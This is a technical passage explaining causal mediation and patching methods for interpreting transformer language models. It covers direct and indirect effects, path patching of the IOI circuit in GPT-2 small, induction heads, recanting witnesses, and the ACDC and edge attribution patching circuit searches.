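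For the natural direct effect, the later components are frozen at their values from the ordinary run, so the change reaches the logits only through the skip connections. On a single prompt, this is the same as the controlled direct effect with $z$ set to those values. Freezing only some of the later components, or only some edges, gives effects along chosen paths.

In many papers, including that of Vig and colleagues, $X$ is instead the edit to the prompt and $Z$ is the component. Overwriting one component with its value from the edited prompt then measures the natural indirect effect of the edit through that component. The same measurement can therefore be called a total effect of the component in one paper and an indirect effect of the prompt edit in another.

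### Two small examples

In the first example, one component backs up another. The component $a$ adds its value to the output directly, and a later component $m$ makes up for any shortfall:

$$m = \max(0,\, 1 - a), \qquad y = a + m$$

With $a = 1$, $m$ is 0 and the output is 1. If we set $a$ to 0 and let $m$ respond, $m$ rises to 1 and the output is still 1, so the total effect is 0. If we set $a$ to 0 but hold $m$ at 0, the output falls to 0, so the direct effect is −1. If we leave $a$ at 1 and set $m$ to 1, its value when $a$ was 0, the output is 2, so the indirect effect is +1. From ordinary patching, we might conclude that $a$ does nothing, although its direct and indirect effects are large and cancel.

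In the second example, the output is a product:

$$m = a, \qquad y = a \cdot m$$

Changing $a$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the total effect is −1. Setting $a$ to 0 while holding $m$ at 1 also lowers the output to 0, as does setting $m$ to 0 while holding $a$ at 1. The direct and indirect effects are therefore −1 each, and their sum is twice the total effect. If $a$ and $m$ both start at 0, raising both to 1 raises the output by 1, but raising only one does nothing because the other is still 0. In this case the total effect is 1, and the direct and indirect effects are both 0.

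| Example | Change in $a$ | Total | Direct | Indirect | Total minus the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 to 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Product | 1 to 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Product | 0 to 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

So the total effect can differ from the sum of the direct and indirect effects, and the split between them depends on the starting point. The last column shows the interaction, the part of the total that neither change produces on its own. Every attention head in a transformer contains a product of this kind, because it multiplies attention weights by values.

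Pearl describes a patient who matches the last row. The patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, but its controlled direct effect is not zero if we fix the aspirin at some positive dose.

Pearl also proved a relation that holds in every case:

$$\text{total}(x^* \to x) \;=\; \text{indirect}(x^* \to x) \;-\; \text{direct}(x \to x^*)$$

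For the product going from 0 to 1, this gives $0 - (-1) = 1$. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the formula becomes the usual sum of the direct and indirect effects.

### Mediation and amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal.

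The product above is an example of amplification because $m$ scales the signal from $a$. If we keep $m = a$ but make the output $y = m$, we get mediation instead. In both models, starting from $a = 1$, overwriting either $a$ or $m$ with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The models differ only when we set $a$ to 0 and hold $m$ at 1, which leaves the output at 1 under mediation but lowers it to 0 under amplification. To distinguish the two, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which sends the change along only chosen connections.

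Trying more replacement values would also separate these two models, since setting $a$ to 0.5 gives 0.5 under mediation and 0.25 under amplification. But this doesn't work in general. With $m = a$ and a starting value of $a = 1$, the models $y = a \cdot m$ and $y = a^2 - a + m$ agree whenever we set only $a$ or only $m$, whatever the value, but the direct effect of lowering $a$ to 0 is −1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

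*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves that such pairs always exist when one component's output is a linear function of the other's (plus a constant). If the possible explanations form the space of all polynomials of degree up to three, patching one component at a time can't detect 30% of that space's dimensions with two components, and 71.4% with five. These proofs concern idealised connections. In 185 runs of three real language models, Kadu and colleagues found no explanation of this kind that was completely invisible to single patches. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction they predicted from each connection was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both components at once as when they patched one at a time.

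### Reading the direct path from the logits

A shortcut called direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct contribution without any patching. Because the final stream is a sum of component outputs, the logits are also a sum with one term per component if we treat the last normalisation as a fixed linear step. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives the term for a single token as the dot product of the component's output with that token's unembedding vector. For the IOI task, we take the difference between two tokens:

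$$\text{direct contribution of } h \;=\; \frac{(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot h}{\sigma}$$

Here $h$ is the component's output at the last position, $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two names, and $\sigma$ is the divisor from the final normalisation. The expression gives how much the logit difference would fall if we replaced $h$ with zero while holding $\sigma$ and all later components fixed. One ordinary run is enough to compute it for every component in the model.

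The method works for the logit difference because that measure is nearly linear in the residual stream, but it wouldn't work for probabilities. How much a given contribution changes a probability depends on what all the other components have added. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 might raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40.

Because direct logit attribution measures only the direct path, a head that works entirely by changing where later heads attend gets a score near zero, however important it is. The method can also overstate a component's effect. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examined a small language model, GELU-4L, in which later components erase some of what earlier ones wrote to the stream, apparently to free up room. Direct logit attribution scores an early head's output as though it had reached the end intact, and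 scores the erasing components separately, as though they were making their own predictions about the next token. In the backup example above, it would give $a$ a score of 1, though removing $a$ does not change the output.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues ran the first large study applying mediation analysis to language models. They tested five versions of GPT-2, from a distilled one with 82 million parameters to one with 1.5 billion. They measured the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the probability was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect of the substitution was $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. Over 2,873 prompts made from 17 templates and 169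 professions, the total effect averaged 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights.

To study attention, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and measured the indirect effect of this edit through each head by overwriting the head's attention weights. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them. The first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The heads' separate effects summed to nearly the effect of changing all heads at once, with a difference of between 0.7% and 11.3% across the five models.

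Neurons behaved very differently on the profession prompts. Neurons here are the individual numbers in the model's representation of the profession word at each layer. In GPT-2 small, changing them one at a time had effects that added up to 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another, but much of this gap could come from the measure. A ratio of probabilities is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. A thousand neurons that each added 0.0047 to the logit difference would have separate effects totalling about 4.7 and a joint effect of about 109, even if they did not interact. The distortion is slight in the attention experiment because the effects were much smaller (the total was 0.25 in GPT-2 small).

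Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects for attention heads added up to roughly the total effect. They called this surprising in such a nonlinear model, and showed that it follows if the indirect effect is the same whichever prompt you start from.

### How large the interactions are

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why the sum came out nearly right and show that it often doesn't. Noising and denoising both measure a natural indirect effect of the prompt edit in Pearl's sense, but from opposite starting points, and the gap between them is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Skip connections guarantee that every component has such a bypass. For a smooth output measure, the interaction is

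$$\delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change that the edit causes in the component's output, $\delta_B$ is the change it causes in the bypass, and $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output measure over the region between the runs. The interaction is small if the edit barely moves either of them, or if the rest of the network is close to linear. Changing "she" to "he" is a small edit.

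Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by each measure and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, a task whose two prompts differ in one word. For IOI it was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the IOI figure with unrelated names fell to 0.15. On the gender bias task, the correlation was only 0.603 even though the totals were nearly additive, so near-additive totals don't guarantee that both measures pick out the same heads.

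The disagreement affects some of the best-known heads in the IOI sub-circuit. Wang and colleagues called the heads that copy the remaining name to the output "name movers". Restoring one of them, head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero), on the counterfactual prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting the same head on the clean prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, ranking it 12th.

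Other heads showed the opposite pattern. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising. The counterfactual prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads by itself has little effect. A researcher who uses only noising or only denoising will therefore miss a predictable group of heads.

Kadu and colleagues measured the interaction between specific pairs of heads. They paired name movers with S-inhibition heads, which make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, and compared four runs: one with neither output changed, one with each changed alone, and one with both changed. Write $Y(u, v)$ for the logit difference when the S-inhibition head has output $u$ and the name mover has output $v$, with 0 standing for the clean output. The interaction is

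$$Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

The median interaction was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, although the largest value for a given pair of heads and prompt was typically about 17%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise.

This is consistent with the large interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for a name mover, because their figure covers its interaction with the rest of the model, while Kadu and colleagues tested one partner at a time. S-inhibition heads are also thought to act by changing where the name mover attends, and Kadu and colleagues blocked that route by setting the name mover's output by hand.

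## Path patching: changing the signal on chosen paths only

Activation patching can show that a head in layer 7 matters for the IOI task, but not which routes its influence takes. Path patching changes the signal on chosen routes and leaves the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find out which heads in GPT-2 small feed into which others.

### One sender and one receiver

The sender is an attention head $h$. The receiver $r$ is a place where signals arrive: the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The method takes a clean prompt, a counterfactual prompt (here, the one with three unrelated names) and four runs of the model:

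1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again. Give $h$ its counterfactual output from run 1 and hold every other head at its clean output from run 2. Let the MLP blocks and the normalisation steps recompute. Save the value that arrives at $r$.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, with no heads frozen. Overwrite only $r$, using the value saved in run 3, and let everything after $r$ respond.

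The change in the logit difference between runs 2 and 4 measures how important the connection from $h$ to $r$ is. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

In run 3, the frozen heads stop the change from reaching $r$ through any other head. In run 4, the change spreads from $r$ by every available route. The result therefore combines the direct effect of $h$ on $r$ with the total effect of $r$ on the output.

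"Direct" has a loose meaning here, because run 3 recomputes the MLP blocks and the signal can pass through any of them. A head in the ninth layer has 35,152 paths to the logits. Freezing the other heads leaves 16 of them, and freezing the MLP blocks too would leave one. Some later work freezes both. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes a version that freezes every component off the tested path, so its direct effects are not quite the same quantity as those of Wang and colleagues.

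### Working back from the logits

Wang and colleagues started at the output and repeatedly asked which heads feed the ones they had already found. In their notation, head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three, called name movers, attend from the final "to" to "Mary" with an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than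 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name movers, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads protect the model from being confidently wrong.

The next receivers were the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues did not trace the values, which seemed simply to copy names, or the keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, called the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), had a significant effect through the queries. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

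S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", and they could be passing on two kinds of information: which name to avoid, or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that inverted or randomised one or both signals, and overwrote the four heads' outputs with their values from those prompts. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

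where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Inverting both signals gave a logit difference of −3.16, which means that the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads never attend directly to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching into their values at the second "John" identified four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads and attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less clear. Patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" then identified heads 2.2 and 4.11,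 which attend to the previous token.

Wang and colleagues also checked what information the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from prompts where positions were altered, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads usually promote the token that followed the current one earlier in the text, but here they indicate a position.

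| Group | Heads | What they do | Receiver that led to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Logits |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Make name movers attend less to "John" | Queries of name movers |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition | Values and keys of S-inhibition heads |
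| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to "went" | Values and keys of S-inhibition heads |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it | Keys of induction heads |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing | Logits, after ablating the name movers |

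Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. Ablating the first MLP block reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the other eleven blocks has little effect, but ablating all eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

The list also depends on the threshold for counting an effect as large. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) automated the backward trace with two cut-offs, one for how far a head's effect must stand out from the average and one for how large the biggest effect on a receiver must be. For IOI in GPT-2 small, different settings gave from 13 heads, which reproduced 27% of the logit difference, to 115 heads, which reproduced 114%.

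### Giving every path its own input

The sender-to-receiver procedure tests one connection at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* extends it to claims about any set of complete paths from input to output. The paper's example is a network of two blocks, each with a skip connection:

$$A = x + f_0(x), \qquad Y = A + f_1(A)$$

Suppose we think $f_1$ doesn't use what $f_0$ computes. To test this, we want to change the signal from $f_0$ to $f_1$ without changing the signal from $f_0$ to the output. Both signals run through $A$, so overwriting $A$ would change both.

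The solution is to copy the shared parts of the graph. Wherever a node's output goes to more than one place, we copy the node, along with everything before it, so that each destination gets its own copy. We repeat this until nothing is shared. The graph is then a tree, with a separate copy of the input for each path:

$$Y = x_1 + f_0(x_2) + f_1\big(x_3 + f_0(x_4)\big)$$

If all four copies equal $x$, the output is the same as the original network's. A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. To test it, we feed the clean input to the copies on those paths and the counterfactual input to all the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same. This is the opposite of the sender-to-receiver procedure, which changes a connection suspected of mattering and looks for a large effect.

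For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = \max(0,\, z - 2)$, and change $x$ from 1 to 0. The output falls from $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$ to 0.

| Path that receives the new input | New output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $x \to Y$ | $0 + 2 + f_1(3) = 3$ | −1 |
| $x \to f_0 \to Y$ | $1 + 0 + f_1(3) = 2$ | −2 |
| $x \to f_1 \to Y$ | $1 + 2 + f_1(2) = 3$ | −1 |
| $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to Y$ | $1 + 2 + f_1(1) = 3$ | −1 |
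| All four | 0 | −4 |

The separate effects add up to −5, but the total effect is −4. The block $f_1$ is active only because its two inputs, 1 and 2, together exceed its threshold of 2. Removing either input switches it off, so adding the separate effects counts the same loss of 1 twice, while removing both inputs causes that loss only once.

When $x$ rises from 0 to 1 instead, the four effects are 1, 2, 0 and 0. They add up to 3, but the total effect is 4. Both paths into $f_1$ look unimportant because neither can switch it on alone.

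Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about their hypothetical circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize". Starting from the counterfactual prompt, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the head then recomputes the right signal and passes it on. Starting from the clean prompt and corrupting everything else, one must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron intact. Restoring connections can therefore succeed with only a cross-section of the circuit, while the corruption test requires sparing the whole circuit.

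### Scoring a set of paths

A hypothesis about a real network is rarely exactly right, so *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* defines a score. Write $G(x_r)$ for the ordinary output on the clean input and $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ for the output when the unimportant paths receive the counterfactual input $x_c$. Let $\delta$ be some measure of the difference between two outputs. The average unexplained effect of a hypothesis $H$ is

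$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\,\big]$$

where the average runs over pairs of inputs. The average total effect (ATE) is the same quantity when every path receives the counterfactual input. The proportion explained is then

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}}$$

In the small example, with $\delta$ as the absolute difference, the total effect is 4. If we treat only the path through both blocks as unimportant, the unexplained effect is 1, so the hypothesis explains 75% of the total. If we also treat the other path into $f_1$ as unimportant, the hypothesis still explains 75%. If we keep only the two paths through $f_1$, it explains 25%.

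A hypothesis that every path matters scores 100% by definition, so a high score means little unless the set of paths is small. A very bad hypothesis can score below zero. The score measures only whether the chosen paths are sufficient, and a set can be sufficient while omitting other paths that do the same job.

All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. If three blocks compute the same function and a later block averages their outputs, a shared input gives an average that the network could produce, while three different inputs might give one that no input produces. Sharing the input also lets a hypothesis leave out paths that cancel. If $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$, the direct path and the path through $f_0$ each have a large effect alone but almost none together. However, the cancellation might hold only for the kind of text in the test, so the hypothesis might fail on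 other text.

The shared input also makes the method practical to compute. The tree has exponentially many branches, but many of them compute the same thing from the same input, so the software computes each repeated part only once.

### What feeds an induction head

The same paper tests the standard account of induction heads in a small transformer with eight attention heads in each of its two layers and no MLP blocks. The researchers trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and tested it on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 texts it had not seen. Positional information goes into the queries and keys but not the values, so it never enters the residual stream. The researchers used attention patterns to identify a previous token head in the first layer (0.0) and two induction heads in the second (1.5 and 1.6).

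In the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where "Nathan" consists of the tokens "N" and "athan", an induction head at the final "N" should find "athan" through the record that head 0.0 left there. The researchers turned this standard account into three claims about an induction head's inputs:

- The value at "athan" depends only on the token itself, through the skip connection.
- The query at the final "N" depends only on the token itself, also through the skip connection.
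- The key at "athan" depends only on what head 0.0 supplies.

They used randomly chosen texts from the same collection as counterfactual inputs, and measured the absolute change in the loss on each actual next token. When every path through the two induction heads received the counterfactual input, the loss changed by an average of 0.702 per token. This was the baseline, so a hypothesis that does no better than ignoring the induction heads scores 0%.

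The claims about the value, the query and the key scored 64.1%, 48.7% and about 53% when tested separately, but 28.2% when tested together. The standard account therefore explained little more than a quarter of what these two heads do on ordinary text.

The researchers then looked for what was missing and found that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, where they output a transformed copy of the token. An induction head could also read the token from this copy. The first revision let all eight first-layer heads carry the relevant token, which for the key is the one just before "athan". The value claim now scored 86.2% and the query claim 72.6%, but the key claim reached only 55.8%.

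The weak result for the key suggested that earlier tokens also matter. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so an induction head could match a sequence of tokens instead of a single one. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar head in their corrected results. Letting queries and keys use the last three tokens modestly improved the score again.

For the third revision, the researchers looked at individual texts to find the remaining errors. The loss tended to rise on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. They concluded that head 1.5 also has a simpler behaviour, which they called parroting, in which it raises a token's score merely because the token has appeared before. The hypothesis at that stage explained about 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, but only 46% on repeats of less common tokens. To parrot "athan", the head needs information about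 "athan" itself in its key, so the researchers added the paths that carry it.

| Paths allowed into the induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Plus the relevant token through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Plus the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Plus the attended token itself, for the key of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

Adding paths usually raises the score, so the rise alone doesn't prove that each new explanation is right. The case for parroting is stronger because head 1.5's attention patterns also support it. The head keeps attending to certain names whatever the context. More than a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and the heads may have other functions that nobody has identified.

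### The recanting witness

Pearl had already defined the effect of a change along chosen paths in 2001. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when data from experiments can determine it. To define the effect of changing $Z$ from $z^*$ to $z$, we first choose a set $g$ of edges that may transmit the change. Every variable then follows a modified rule:

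$$f_g(\mathrm{pa}_g) = f(\mathrm{pa}_g,\; \mathrm{pa}^*_{\bar g})$$

$\mathrm{pa}_g$ are the variable's direct causes along edges in $g$, which respond to the change, and $\mathrm{pa}^*_{\bar g}$ are its other direct causes, fixed at the values they would have had under $z^*$. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the change in this modified system. It equals Pearl's natural direct effect when $g$ contains only the edge from $Z$ to the outcome, and his natural indirect effect when $g$ contains every edge except that one.

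The tree copy computes a path-specific effect, but it is easy to confuse which paths change. The paths that are important under the hypothesis keep their reference values, and the unimportant paths carry the change.

Avin and colleagues use the example of AZT, an AIDS drug. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia and both treatments can all affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it. We then need to use two values for pneumonia at once, the value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use.

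Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has different values on different paths. A variable is a recanting witness if an open path leads to it from the cause, and both an open path and a blocked path lead from it to the outcome. They proved that no combination of experiments can then determine the path-specific effect in general, although there are exceptions, such as linear models.

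Their proof constructs two systems that agree in every possible experiment but have different path-specific effects. Recast in terms of the AZT example, each system is a population with three equally common types of patient:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 gets pneumonia | Only without AZT | Only with AZT | Only with AZT |
| Population 2 gets pneumonia | Never | Only with AZT | Always |

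In both populations, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. Suppose doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients who have pneumonia, and patients die only of untreated pneumonia. If patients received AZT but only the antibiotics they would have received without it, types 2 and 3 would die in the first population, and only type 2 in the second. The effect is twice as large in the first population, but we couldn't tell from a randomised trial which population we had.

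We can answer the same question for painkillers. In this example, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we never have to give headaches two values at once.

By this definition, recanting witnesses are common in residual networks. Each component feeds nearly every later one, so any hypothesis that changes one of a component's connections and preserves another gives that component two values. In the procedure of Wang and colleagues, every sender is a recanting witness, since it sends its counterfactual output to the receiver and its clean output everywhere else.

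A recanting witness prevents medical studies from measuring a path-specific effect because nobody can observe both of its values in the same patient. In a network, we can save both values and send each along a different edge, so we can calculate the path-specific effect for each pair of prompts.

### Cost and unnatural inputs

The calculation can still take a lot of compute. In GPT-2 small, the first step of the backward trace tests all 144 heads as senders. Each head it finds then becomes a receiver, and the trace tests all the heads in earlier layers as senders to it. Andersen and colleagues applied the procedure to models with up to 7 billion parameters, considering only attention heads, and the compute required limited how many cut-offs they could try on the largest model.

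To save computation, they first discarded heads that scored low on an easily computed measure based on weights and activations. This removed 56% of the heads on average. Path patching on the remaining heads took about 60% to 93% less computation than on the full model. The shortcut missed some heads, especially in the larger GPT-2 model. For IOI in GPT-2 large, the full procedure selected 193 heads that reproduced 93% of the logit difference. The faster version found fewer than half of them, and these reproduced 68% of the difference.

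Because path patching takes a lot of compute, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches to whole layers of the residual stream and using path patching only at the end, to see which of the remaining components interact. Patching one connection still changes every path that uses it. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) proposes a way to change a single complete path instead.

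A harder problem is that path patching gives components combinations of inputs that no prompt would produce. In run 3 of the sender-to-receiver procedure, the receiver gets one head's output from a sentence about Anna, Peter and Tom, and all the other heads' outputs from a sentence about Mary and John. The model never received such a mixture in training, so its response might not reflect how it normally works.

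A closely matched counterfactual prompt makes the mixture less strange. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* compares two ways of changing a number in prompts such as "The organization estimates that 42-", which GPT-2 small completes with another number 88.1% of the time. When the researchers changed only the input to head 5.6, adding random noise to the number reduced the rate of number completions to 82.5%, while replacing it with a different number left the rate at 88.0%. They attribute the difference to head 5.6 helping to recognise that a number is present, which noise disrupts but a different number doesn't. Replacing the number therefore excluded a head that didn't use the number's value. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't say which method is more accurate without knowing the true mechanism.

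The effects of patching components separately don't reliably predict the effect of a new combination of patches. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to data from patching an S-inhibition head and a name mover one at a time, then used it to predict their interaction when both change. The median error was 7.45 logits. The true interactions were so small that predicting zero would have given an error of 0.010.

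## Searching for a sub-circuit edge by edge

Wang and colleagues chose each new receiver by hand when they traced the IOI sub-circuit. Automated searches cover the whole graph, which has 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. They take a set of clean prompts, a matching set of counterfactual prompts and a measure of the behaviour, and return the edges that seem necessary for the behaviour.

### Removing one edge at a time

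Conmy and colleagues call their search Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). It measures damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. The user also chooses a threshold $\tau$. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current sub-circuit $H$.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the embedding last.
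3. At each node $v$, take the incoming edges in turn. Give the edge from $w$ its counterfactual value, keep every edge removed so far at its counterfactual value too, and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. Remove the edge permanently if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

5. Otherwise restore it. Go on to the next edge, and then to the next node.

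The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so the damage from thousands of harmless-looking removals can add up. The algorithm tests each edge only once, and each test needs its own run of the model, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) state in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that one run of the algorithm on GPT-2 small still took 5.2 hours with 200 IOI prompts.

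Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against sub-circuits previously found by hand. On the year-completion task, one run kept 68 edges, all among the 262 in their version of the manually identified sub-circuit, so it recovered about a quarter of them. On IOI, a run with $\tau = 0.0575$ kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed.

A single run can make a method look better than it is, so they also varied the threshold and plotted the share of correct edges found against the share of wrong edges included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. In the table's docstring task, a four-layer model has to predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The last column gives results for an older method that learns which components to keep.

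| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own measure | Learned component mask with KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 |
| Year completion | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 |

The choice of ablation matters as much as the choice of measure. Two of the test models were tiny transformers compiled from programs, so their true sub-circuits are known. ACDC scored 0.679 and 0.200 on them when it replaced the values on removed edges with counterfactual ones, and a perfect 1 on both when it replaced them with zeros. The correct edges are less certain for the language models. Wang and colleagues identified heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to fill in the connections between groups of heads, which gave 1,041 edges.

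ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When the goal is to keep the logit difference high, removing a negative name mover counts as an improvement, so ACDC removes the head. No threshold recovered these heads with that measure. With KL divergence, a threshold of 0.00398 recovered them, but the resulting circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented.

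### Why the visiting order matters

A greedy search like this can return different sub-circuits depending on which edge it tests first. Conmy and colleagues usually visited higher-numbered heads first within a layer, but on an induction task they got better results by visiting lower-numbered ones first. They also built a small example that shows the problem clearly. Two heads output $a$ and $b$, and an MLP block computes

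$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b)$$

For inputs of 0 or 1, this is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1. Suppose both are 1. Setting $a$ to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, so ACDC removes the edge from $a$. Setting $b$ to 0 now lowers $y$ to 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from $b$. If it had tested $b$ first, it would have kept the edge from $a$ instead. Either way, the sub-circuit works, but it contains only one of two equally good inputs.

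### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient. Neel Nanda proposed it, and Syed and colleagues developed the version for edges, edge attribution patching (EAP). Take an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, and let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the output of $u$ on the clean and counterfactual prompts. The input to $v$ is a sum, so patching the edge changes that input by exactly $z'_u - z_u$. If the measure $M$ were linear in the input, the change in $M$ would be this difference times the slope. A first-order Taylor expansion treats it as linear near the clean run:

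$$M(\text{edge } u \to v \text{ patched}) - M(\text{clean}) \;\approx\; (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v}$$

Here $\mathrm{in}_v$ is the input to $v$. One forward pass on the counterfactual prompt gives every $z'_u$. One forward pass on the clean prompt gives every $z_u$, and one backward pass from there gives every slope. Each edge score is then a dot product, so each pair of prompts needs three passes instead of 32,491.

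The node version uses the slope with respect to the output of $u$. By the chain rule, this equals the sum of the slopes at all the inputs that $u$ feeds, so a node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. A node whose edges have one strongly positive score and one strongly negative score can therefore score close to zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) avoids this cancellation by summing the absolute values of the edge scores. The rest of that paper is about a different way of analysing gradients, discussed below.

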